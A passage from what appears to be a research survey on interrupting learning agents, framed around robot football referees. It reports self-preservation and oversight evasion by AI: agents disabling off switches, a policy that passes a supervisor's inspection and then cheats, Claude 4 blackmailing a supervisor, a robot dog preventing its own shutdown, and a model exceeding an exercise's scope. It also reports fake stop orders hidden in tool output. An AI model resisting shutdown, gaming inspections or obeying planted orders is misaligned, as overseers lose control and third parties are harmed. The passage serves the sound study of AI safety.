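Learners can also discard too much. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with two options, worth 0.45 and 0.30 at a discount rate of 0.9. The second can lead to a good or a bad outcome, and an interruption always follows the bad one. If the learner deletes every attempt that contains an interruption, it keeps only the good outcomes and values the second option at 0.60. It then chooses the second option, even though it is worse, and gets interrupted more often.

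The deleted attempts in that example include bad luck unrelated to the interruption. Discarding single steps avoids this as long as an interruption changes only the agents' actions, and not the results of a given set of actions. For example, if a crash causes a halt, a robot should keep the step that led to the crash and discard only the steps on which the switch made it brake.

Even then, interruptions can make agents practise some situations more than others. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this may steer the agents towards one stable pattern of play when several are possible. They also expect neural networks to adapt too closely to the states that interruptions push agents into, and suggest giving more weight in training to experience from long uninterrupted periods.

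### When the other agent is a rival

In a zero-sum match, a learner that is indifferent to being stopped may still learn to profit when its rival is stopped. This follows from how the learning rules work, though neither Orseau and Armstrong nor El Mhamdi and colleagues prove it for a match.

Suppose blue can attack through square X, where it faces a yellow defender. From X, the attack is worth 3 if the defender is active and 10 if it stands still. Half the time, the referee calls a halt as blue arrives. Both robots must then brake, and the attempt ends. Without halts, moving onto X would be worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7.

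Let blue be an independent Q-learner whose state includes whether a halt is in force. It values X by the best action it could take, but it takes yellow's behaviour as it finds it, and during a halt yellow is standing still. Since θ is below 1 in training, blue occasionally ignores a halt and shoots past the motionless defender. If the simulator counts these goals, blue learns that a halt on X is worth 10:

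0.9 × (½ × 3 + ½ × 10) = 5.85

Blue would now pass up a different attack worth 4 to go to X, where its own switch also stops it and the attack really earns 0.9 × ½ × 3, or 1.35. It has learned to seek halts and earns less as a result. If the simulator disallows late goals, blue values X at 1.35 and avoids it even when the alternative is worth only 2.

| Blue's learning method | Value of moving onto X | Effect |
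|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning, late goals count | 5.85 | Seeks halts |
| Independent Q-learning, late goals disallowed | 1.35 | Avoids halts |
| Q-learning that discards overruled steps and leaves halts out of its state | 2.7 in the long run | Neutral |
| Minimax-Q, late goals count | 2.7 | Neutral |

In the third row, the switch still receives the halt signal, but the part of the software that estimates values does not. This fits Hudson's observation that the 2016 approach needs states without shutdown signals. Hiding the signal this way is feasible in a simple learner, but hard to guarantee in a robot whose cameras show that everyone else has stopped.

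Minimax-Q, which Littman used for simulated football, records joint actions and assumes the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. It therefore values X as if the defender will block, however often the referee has stopped the defender. El Mhamdi and colleagues list minimax-Q among the rules whose updates do not depend on interruptions. They note that each agent must know the others' estimates, but in a zero-sum match these are its own with the sign reversed. However, minimax-Q does not exploit a rival's weaknesses, so a team that predicts its opponents' actions and chooses the best reply is likely to score more against weak ones. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that such predictions make an agent's choices depend on interruptions again. If blue expects the defender to stand still half the time, its estimate returns to 5.85.

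Discarding overruled steps does not remove every advantage either. Suppose yellow trained with Sarsa and learned to keep its defenders away from places where the referee often calls halts. Blue will find those places poorly guarded even when no halt is in force, and will learn to attack there. Blue then benefits from halts that happened in yellow's training, possibly before the two teams met. Dynamic safe interruptibility permits this because its definition takes the rival's current estimates as given.

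Signals that bind only one team create a more direct incentive. When a yellow card forces the yellow team to remove a robot, the blue team can keep playing against a weaker side. No rule about how blue handles its own halts will stop it from learning which of its moves lead to cards for the other team.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) is the closest formal work on accepting intervention during a contest. It models a defender that faces an adversary and can either act on its own or ask a human who has already seen the adversary's move. If the defender is unsure of the payoffs and the human always picks the better move for it, the defender does best to ask. If the human chooses at random, asking is never better than acting alone, and if the human works against the defender, it never asks.

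That human is on the defender's side, but a referee is neutral. Being unsure of the payoffs gives blue no comparable reason to accept a referee's halt, because a halt is not advice about how to win. Dable-Heath and colleagues also leave open whether agents that are initially willing to ask could learn to stop asking.

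## What have learning agents done when they were interrupted?

Under Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, a Q-learner should end up indifferent to interruptions, while an ordinary Sarsa learner may learn to avoid them. Researchers have tested such predictions mainly on small grids, with one agent and no opponent.

### A button that disables the off switch

The best-known test, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), places an agent in a warehouse made of square cells, where it has to reach a goal through a narrow corridor. One cell in the corridor interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. A button away from the direct route disables the interruption.

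Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose that the direct route takes nine steps and the button adds four. The two plans then earn, on average:

ignore the button: ½ × 41 + ½ × (−100) = −29.5

press the button: 50 − 13 = 37

The agent earns more reward by pressing the button. The researchers wanted an agent that leaves the button alone, so they measured safety with a second score, hidden from the agent. This score counts only the reward from episodes without an interruption, so an agent that ignores the button scores 41, compared with 37 for one that presses it.

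Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which is on-policy and adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not. They differed for the same reason Sarsa and Q-learning do. Time spent stuck in the corridor lowered A2C's estimate of the direct route's value but not Rainbow's.

The theorem's prediction held here even though both algorithms used small neural networks instead of the tables of estimates that its proof assumes. However, the researchers dropped the worst quarter of the 20 training runs because A2C was unstable.

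Rainbow's result also depended on a small change to its program, which made it record "up" when an interruption replaced its choice of "left" with "up". Without this change, it would have made the same error as the robot whose power an official cuts, and the button would have looked useful again.

Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions but still misbehaved in another task from the same suite. In that task, taking a shortcut loses the agent 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can tell whether one is. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when nobody was supervising. Penalties are part of the reward that Q-learning responds to, so a robot footballer that is indifferent to halts could still learn to foul whenever the referee can't see it.

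### A model of modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the theory to many more kinds of intervention. Their model starts with the usual states, actions, rewards and discount rate, plus the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It adds a rule for what happens to the agent's choice:

P(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. If nobody intervenes, it equals π(a | s), the probability the policy gives to a. Under a strictly enforced halt, it is 1 for "brake" and 0 for every other action. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when an inspector checks how a robot would behave in other situations before letting it play.

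A learner can avoid modifications in two ways. It can steer towards situations where the modifications are less restrictive, for example by hiding from the referee or disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the rule lets its actions through. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a program meant to block its dangerous actions.

They compared four algorithms. Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa, and Virtual Sarsa works like Safe-Sarsa. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those that collect the most reward, whatever the reason.

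| Algorithm | What it aims at in the long run | Steers away from modifications? | Adapts its policy to get past the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best policy for a world without modifications | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | The same | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | A policy that allows for later modifications but not for one to the current action | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | The most reward with the modifications in place | Yes | Yes |

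The proofs for the first three, like the 2016 proofs, require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable policy to converge to. For example, if a supervisor blocks an action only when the policy always chooses it, the action looks best until the agent commits to it, and then the blocking makes it look worse than another action.

Leike and colleagues explained the off-switch result by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. That explanation is incomplete, because Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning even though it is on-policy in the sense that it samples from its current policy. What an algorithm optimises, including which next action its updates use, is a more reliable guide to how the agent will respond to interruption.

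### Behaving well only in the test

In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the other place. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honesty earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality.

Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, for a reward of −3. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The averages below follow from the rewards.

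| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy (none learned it) | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

For Q-learning, the average is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. It treats the forced abort as a different action from the exploit it chose, so it still values the exploit in reality at 3. Empirical Sarsa makes the same mistake once it is in reality, but its estimate for going there includes the aborts that followed, so it stays in the simulation. Evolution strategies find the policy that passes the inspection and cheats afterwards.

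Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of the four, despite earning the least, because their behavior lets the supervisor see the flaw in the reward. A team choosing software for a tournament would prefer the other two, which earn more. An inspection before a match is therefore weak evidence of how a policy selected purely for winning will behave during the match, at least if the policy can distinguish the two.

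### Which action to record

Langlois and Everitt also ran the four algorithms on a slightly modified off-switch grid. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. Some Virtual Sarsa runs alternated between the two behaviors during training, probably because the researchers used a fixed learning rate. With the shrinking rate that the proofs require, agents learned too slowly how bad a permanent interruption is.

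A second grid, also adapted from the 2017 suite, shows the drawback of indifference to interruption. A bottle of whisky stands between the agent and its goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90 percent of the time. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they valued the position after the bottle as if they could still walk straight to the goal. The two algorithms that had disabled the off switch avoided the bottle.

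Designers can make a Q-learning agent ignore some interventions and adapt to others by choosing which action it records. The agent ignores an intervention if it records the action it carried out, and adapts to it if it records the action it chose. A robot footballer should therefore record "brake" when a referee halts it, but record the command it sent when a wheel slips. To do this, its software has to identify why the robot did not move as commanded. The method fails when an inspector intervenes based on the agent's whole policy, because no single action in the current state accounts for the intervention.

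For Sarsa, recording the right action is not enough, because it also needs the Safe-Sarsa repair to become indifferent to halts.

Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts the policy directly, on a one-step task with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The task's rule favoured actions that the policy made unlikely. Evolution strategies learned to choose mostly the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46, and REINFORCE earned −0.54. They left a full account of REINFORCE's behaviour to later work, which is a significant gap because A2C and PPO belong to the same broad family.

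### Moving the agent into a simulation

If an agent avoids interruptions because they reduce its reward, designers can try to ensure that it loses no reward when interrupted. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) proposed a stop button that disconnects the agent from its robot body. The robot halts, and a person can steer it by remote control. Meanwhile, the agent receives sensor data from a simulated copy of the world and controls a simulated robot there, so it keeps earning reward.

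One experiment uses a Q-learner on a grid. The agent earns 10 points for each step on a blue cell and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human walks around and sometimes presses a button that moves the agent away from the blue cell. The agent can disable the button if it reaches it first. Each trial lasts 1,000 steps, and training takes 10,000 trials.

| Condition | Reward per trial | Disables the button? |
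|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulated world, gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulated world, immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The agent loses 11 points for each step away from the blue cell, so it loses the equivalent of 392 steps to the interruptions in the second row. Disabling the button takes only two steps.

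The likely reason a Q-learner disabled the button is again which action was recorded. When remote control moves the agent off the blue cell, the learner records the action it chose, followed by a bad result, so it treats the interruption as part of the environment.

The last two rows differ in how the agent returns to its body. An agent that returns immediately is away from the blue cell and loses reward walking back. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, this agent disabled the button every time. With the gradual method, a copy of the agent that cannot learn drives the robot back while the original stays in the simulation. The original returns only when the copy reaches the highest reward the agent has ever observed. With a robot footballer rewarded only for goals, the original would have to wait until the robot next scored.

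The method's main weakness is that it relies on deceiving the agent, so it works only while the agent cannot tell the simulation from the world. Riedl and Harrison offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect or change its own code. They also warn that the simulation must be as hard as reality, because a harder one would give the agent a reason to avoid the button and an easier one would give it a reason to seek interruptions. In football, the simulation would also have to include the opponents. If the simulated opponents defended worse than the real ones, the robot could learn to provoke halts.

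Deceiving a robot about a stoppage also conflicts with what a referee requires. The robot has to keep away from the ball and line up for the restart, which it can't do unless it knows that play has stopped.

### Experiments from 2026

In a more recent paper, *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, a simulated spacecraft receives an emergency stop whenever it descends too fast near the ground. One learner is trained only to avoid these stops, with a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 for anything else. It learns to stay off the ground, which prevents stops but means it never lands.

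If a supervisor stops every move that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops. When the supervisor stops only one bad move in one situation, many policies avoid it, but most of them are useless. A footballer trained only to avoid the referee's whistle could similarly succeed by never going near the ball. A second learner, which started from an existing, imperfect policy and changed it to reduce stops, did learn to land.

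*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a simulated "child" that earns a reward for its own activity and another for serving the requests of a "mother", who can interrupt it. The child can also switch her off. This uses up one step, after which the child earns its own reward r at every step without interruption, a total of

γr / (1 − γ)

For instance, this is worth 54 when the discount rate is 0.9 and r is 6. In the study's own setting, the child prefers to keep the mother only if the reward for serving her is at least about 0.82 times r. When the researchers set r to 6, the child frequently switched her off in all five runs of each "STOP" condition. In the "correction" conditions, the probability that the child switched her off rounded to zero.

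In a competition, the threshold rises with the prize. A fixed bonus for obeying the referee may be enough in a friendly match but too small in a final, if the designers have made winning the final worth more. They would have to raise the bonus along with the prize.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the off-switch grid. The prompts showed the grid and the possible moves without explaining the goal or the interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden safety score, 41.3, against an estimated maximum of about 40. But its written reasoning mistakenly treated the interruption cell as an object to collect. When the cell stopped it, the model wrote that the object "must have been picked up".

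Low scores are just as hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini scored −45.9 in episodes limited to 50 steps, where an agent that never reaches the goal scores −50. The model mostly failed to find the goal, so we can learn little from its score about how it responds to interruptions. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on four other tasks from the suite. Where the visible reward differed from the safety score, training raised the reward without making the models safer.

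### Seeking a stop

Software can also gain by stopping the game. Tom Murphy's paper in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013* describes a program that plays Nintendo games. SIGBOVIK is a humorous computing conference, but the program is real. It analyses a recording of a person playing, finds values in the game's memory that tend to rise, and treats further rises as progress. It then tries many sequences of button presses on saved copies of the game and keeps the most promising. It learns what to aim for but finds its moves by search, so it is not a reinforcement learner in the usual sense.

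The program played Tetris, a game of stacking falling blocks, so badly that it did not complete a single line. Just before the next block would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. It could pause because Murphy had used the same button to get through the menus in the recording.

In Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, the program used the pause more productively. With one life left, it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until its search produced a good sequence of moves. Then it resumed and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy suspects that a paused game still looked like modest progress to the program, because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

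A football team could also benefit from a stoppage, either by postponing a loss or by gaining time to compute. Murphy's program can pause the game itself, but a team has to get the referee to stop play. The Small Size League also limits timeouts and preparation after a halt, so a team gains less time to compute.

Agents can have a related incentive to end an episode early. Leike and colleagues point out that if being shut down gives a return of 0, an agent that expects a negative return can do better by switching itself off. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every goal it concedes, earns nothing for scoring, and expects to concede three more. Ignoring discounting, playing on is worth −3 and forcing an early end is worth 0. The Small Size League's forfeit rule removes this incentive in most matches, because a team that forfeits loses 10–0.

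The off-switch grid is a poor test for this failure. An interrupted agent keeps losing a point per step until the episode ends, so stopping doesn't reduce its losses. If the interruption ended the episode immediately, an agent that had not yet found the goal could learn to walk into the interruption cell, because it would lose only a few points that way instead of 100 by wandering around.

### From a grid to a match

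Published experiments in which a neutral outsider tells competing learners to stop are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. Some recent work on AI and refereeing builds systems that make the calls. In *SoccerRef-Agents*, Meng, Song and colleagues (2026) built a system to judge fouls and a test set of more than 1,200 refereeing questions and 600 video clips. Judging fouls is a separate problem from getting learning players to obey the calls. Leike and colleagues left multi-agent problems out of their suite because such problems were harder to express as grids.

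The single-agent results still apply to part of the problem. A robot footballer that records the wrong action when the referee overrules it will make the same error as the agent on the grid, whether or not it has an opponent. A policy can also pass an inspection and cheat afterwards with or without an opponent. The builders of an algorithm that fails on a grid with a few dozen cells have good reason to expect trouble on a real pitch.

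Success on the grid is much weaker evidence. The interruption there comes at a fixed place with a fixed probability, while a referee responds to what the players do. The grid's interruption also stops only the agent, so the agent can't profit from a rival being stopped. In the worked example of an attack through square X, an independent Q-learner learns to seek halts because the defender stands still during them. That example is a calculation, and nobody appears to have tested it with trained players. The grid also has no rival that learns how the agent behaves around halts and exploits it, as Littman's challengers exploited fixed habits in simulated football.

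## Do language models stop when told to in the middle of a task?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when other software runs the commands it writes and shows it the results. Agents now do long jobs such as repairing programs. An agent told to stop halfway cannot both obey and finish the job. A robot footballer told to halt in front of an open goal is in much the same position.

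The learners on the grids had to find out by trial and error what they would lose by being interrupted. A language model can infer this from the wording of its first stop order. Researchers can also give it a written rule that puts stop orders ahead of its task, and they have tested how well such rules work.

### A shutdown during a maths test

*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, describes the best-known experiment. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem, and partway through, a message warned it that the next request would shut it down. A separate script enforced the shutdown, but the models could interfere with it. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

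Thorstad gives results for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025. They resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When they were instructed to allow it, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent with the added instruction to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2 percent only when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

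The figures of 88 to 95 percent are weak evidence of disobedience. As Thorstad points out, the models had orders to complete a task and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. A robot footballer would also play on if nobody had programmed it to respond to halts. Grok 4's 72 percent is more worrying because the model was told to allow the shutdown and usually didn't.

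### Unclear instructions or a drive to finish?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied in 2025 that the models had been given conflicting instructions without a clear indication of which took priority. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored it more strictly. They counted any response to the warning as a failure unless the model immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

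| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown order arrives only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

The models o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation too, since in 89 percent of the failures that followed a plain instruction to allow shutdown, it included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

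BlueDot published a small replication of Palisade's test on o4-mini, using the same measure. The model resisted in about 15 percent of 100 runs when its standing instructions told it to allow a shutdown, compared with 23.4 percent in Palisade's runs. With the DeepMind team's wording, it never resisted.

If a model never fails in n runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

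at 95 percent confidence. That is 0.3 percent for Gemini and 3 percent for the replication. A robot that received 50 stop commands in a match and ignored 3 percent of them would still ignore one or two per match.

Neither team tested Grok 4, the model that resisted most, with the DeepMind wording, so unclear instructions remain an unproven explanation for its resistance. One of the Palisade study's authors replied that a very similar instruction did not eliminate resistance in every model, and argued that researchers who search long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. A prompt that works in one test is therefore limited evidence of what a model will do elsewhere.

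The two teams agree on more than the dispute suggests. Palisade's researchers say they never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and they attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task. The possible explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | A motive to survive predicts | A drive to finish predicts | Unclear instructions predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
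| The order comes after the task | Resistance | Compliance | Compliance | Three models always complied |
| The order has clear priority, and a newer model will replace this one | Resistance | Perhaps some resistance | Compliance | Three models always complied |
| Grok 4 receives the strongest priority instruction | Resistance | Perhaps some resistance | Compliance | Resistance in 2% of runs |

These results count against a survival motive strong enough to override clear instructions, though a weak one could remain. They do not clearly distinguish between the other two explanations. Both may be true, because unclear priorities can lead a model to resist only if it is already inclined to finish its task.

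A model's motive for resisting matters to a referee because a halt is temporary. A model whose only goal was to survive would have no reason to resist, but one trying to complete an attack would have a reason, because the chance to score may be gone when play restarts.

It also matters where the goal comes from. Nanda finds resistance less alarming when the goal comes from the prompt, because the prompt can also put limits on it. Those limits might not restrain a goal acquired in training as easily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that self-preservation helps with so many goals that agents are likely to pursue it whatever they want. On this view, even wanting to finish some maths problems gives a model a reason to resist being stopped. Thorstad objects that agents can have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, so it does not follow that they will resist.

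A drive to finish the task explains some experiments less well. Thorstad recounts a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and blackmailed the supervisor to prevent this. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against misbehaviour in these tests. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to protect other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying patterns from human writing, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If this carried over to sport, an agent might stop when told to but resist the removal of a teammate.

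Thorstad doubts that the Palisade study supports fears of an existential catastrophe. It covered one task with no significant harm at stake, and most of its thirteen models gave little cause for concern once instructed to allow shutdown. The lack of harm matters less for a referee, who needs halts to work in ordinary situations too. Thorstad's point about the single task is fair, but later tests have used other tasks.

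### A robot dog with an off switch

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a follow-up in which a language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room. The model could see through the dog's camera, and the room contained a red shutdown button. When somebody pressed the button, the dog would shut down at the model's next action, so the model still had a chance to respond.

The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicitly instructing it to allow shutdown made this less frequent in simulation but did not eliminate it. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the physical dog could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so it may be no lower than in simulation.

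The Standard Platform League cancels goals scored before an assistant can reach a penalised robot, but cancelling goals would not help if a robot used the delay to disable its own off switch.

### The newest tests

In the maths test and on the robot dog, the models could interfere with an enforced stop. In the October 2026 study by Biyani and colleagues, nothing forces a model to stop, so the study measures obeyed stops only. The researchers inserted six differently worded stop requests at ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks and work sessions, and tested seven models:

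6 × 10 × 150 × 7 = 63,000 responses

A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for the request's digital signature to be checked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3 percent of cases in every setting. Qwen 3.8 27B, an openly available model, failed in 11.7 percent of cases on tasks in a command-line terminal. Grok 4.6 failed in at most 0.4 percent of cases. That rate is far below Grok 4's 72 percent in the maths test, but the two tests are too different to show how much the newer model has improved.

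When models did not stop, they often mentioned their unfinished work. On one set of programming tasks, models explained 14 percent of their failures to stop by saying that the task was nearly finished. On these tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to stop 1.6 percent of the time near the start of a task and 6.1 percent of the time near the end. An agent in a match may likewise be least willing to stop when it is about to score.

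Some models treated the order to stop as a deadline for finishing the task. After receiving a message that it had used 95 percent of its computing budget and must stop, the model Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A robot footballer that made the same mistake would use the two-second grace period to rush its shot.

In recorded sessions with real software developers, roughly 180 of 21,000 responses were failures that came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. They made up 61 percent of the failures in those sessions. Some may be errors of form, since in almost a fifth of all the failures the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" response. Because the test offered "postpone" and "refuse" as responses, some models may have thought that stopping was optional. A referee's program should not offer those two options.

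Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged about 95 and 97 percent for the two sets of benchmark tasks, but 79 percent for the developer sessions, close to the 81 percent for a sample of real use. The developer sessions are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary behaviour. In those sessions, Qwen failed in 6.1 percent of cases, Kimi in 1.8 percent and DeepSeek in 1.7 percent, while the other four models never failed.

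In a broader study, *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) put twelve models through 1,072 simulated scenarios and judged 47.1 percent of the runs unsafe on average. Here too, other problems were more common, and failing to respond properly to an interruption was among the less frequent ones. Models did much worse when the context was misleading or the task was long. However, each run lasted at most four turns, so the models had little time to become committed to a task.

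### Genuine and forged orders

Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues tested the same stop requests as plain text. They also hid a fake stop order in files and query results that the models had to read to do their tasks. The correct response was to ignore it and carry on. The table shows the results of both tests for the terminal tasks, alongside the results with a signature check.

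| Model | Did not obey a genuine order, with a signature check | Did not obey a genuine order, without one | Obeyed a fake order, without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
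| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models that best obeyed genuine orders were generally also the easiest to fool. Whistle detectors have the same trade-off between missed signals and false alarms. A signature check gives an agent another way to tell genuine orders from fake ones.

The signature may not account for the whole improvement. The version with a check also named a trusted operator and reminded the models in each request that they could verify it, and either change could have helped. The comparison with fake orders is also rough, because the fake orders all used one wording while the genuine orders used six.

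Even with a check available, suspicion was the most common stated reason for not stopping on the terminal tasks, at 39 percent of failures. Most of these cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the check when it was suspicious. In a match, an agent would have more reason to be suspicious because its opponent could benefit from a forged stop signal. The agent should therefore verify every stop signal automatically, before the model can speculate about who sent it.

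### Noticing an order and obeying it

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested stop orders that came from the computer an agent was working on. Like a referee, the computer was not the agent's user or owner. The agents had to check a server's health, which took several commands. After the first or second command, a stop order appeared either in that command's output or as a message in the conversation.

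The two OpenAI models in the main test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of the 40 trials. They always mentioned the order to stop when it appeared in the conversation but never when it appeared in the command output. Either way, they ran about two and a half more commands on average, enough to finish most of the work. A message that an agent has received the order is therefore no evidence that it will stop, and neither is the red chest light on a penalised Standard Platform League robot.

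These are old models, and others behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials of the same task. In a separate simulated task with six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped every time, while the other five, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials. When Munirathinam added a program that ended the run as soon as a halt order appeared, all 120 runs stopped, but this isn't evidence that the models were willing to obey, because the program forced them to stop.

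Agents were more likely to withdraw before starting a task than to stop partway through. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew in 82.5 percent of trials when a login notice barred automated agents. Munirathinam suggests that withdrawing is easier before an agent has put work into a task. The user's instructions could also override the notice. When told in the prompt that the server's owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials. A team could similarly tell its agent in the prompt that a referee's halt does not apply, so organisers would need to control or inspect teams' prompts.

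A request to slow down had no measurable effect. The task often needed only one command, so there was little to slow down, and the result is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a speed limit in a match.

Referees also need agents to carry on correctly after an interruption. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests this in long web-browsing tasks, where users interrupt to correct or change their requests. Even powerful models had difficulty handling these interruptions effectively and efficiently. An agent that stops reliably may therefore still resume the wrong task.

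### Contests and restrictions

There appear to be no published experiments in which a neutral referee tells language models to stop while they are competing against each other. In a 2025 experiment, Palisade had models play chess against a stronger engine, but it studied how they try to win, not whether they obey an order to stop.

Cybersecurity exercises are more like a contest with rules. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a player tries to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 this task, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

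Going outside the scope of an exercise is more like leaving the pitch than ignoring a whistle, so the figure does not measure obedience to stop orders. It does show that a model trying to capture a flag may break limits that nothing enforces. When Anthropic assessed other cybersecurity incidents, it found that its models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, except in some cases where they tried to end the task themselves. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real.

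The same persistence appears in ordinary work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or getting around a restriction on data. Anthropic judged that these had minimal real-world impact. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), in most cases Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

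These restrictions were obstacles rather than orders to stop, and an agent may respond differently when a person directly tells it to give up. But a referee also imposes restrictions, such as speed limits and no-go areas, and an agent that treats them as obstacles to winning will look for ways around them.

We cannot tell from the report how common this behaviour is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic believes that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, which fits the DeepMind team's argument about the maths test. It also acknowledges that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. The company has switched off live internet access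 in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

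## Should obedience sit in the reward, in the planner or outside the agent?

Engineers can build obedience into a competing machine in three places. They can put the rules into the reward, so that the agent learns to follow them because it loses points for breaking them. They can put them into the planner, the part of the software that decides which skill to use next, and let programmed rules overrule whatever the agent has learned. Or they can give somebody outside the agent a way to stop it. The choice affects what the agent can trade away for a better chance of winning, how quickly it stops, and what happens if a signal gets lost or the software crashes.

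### Collision penalties in Gran Turismo

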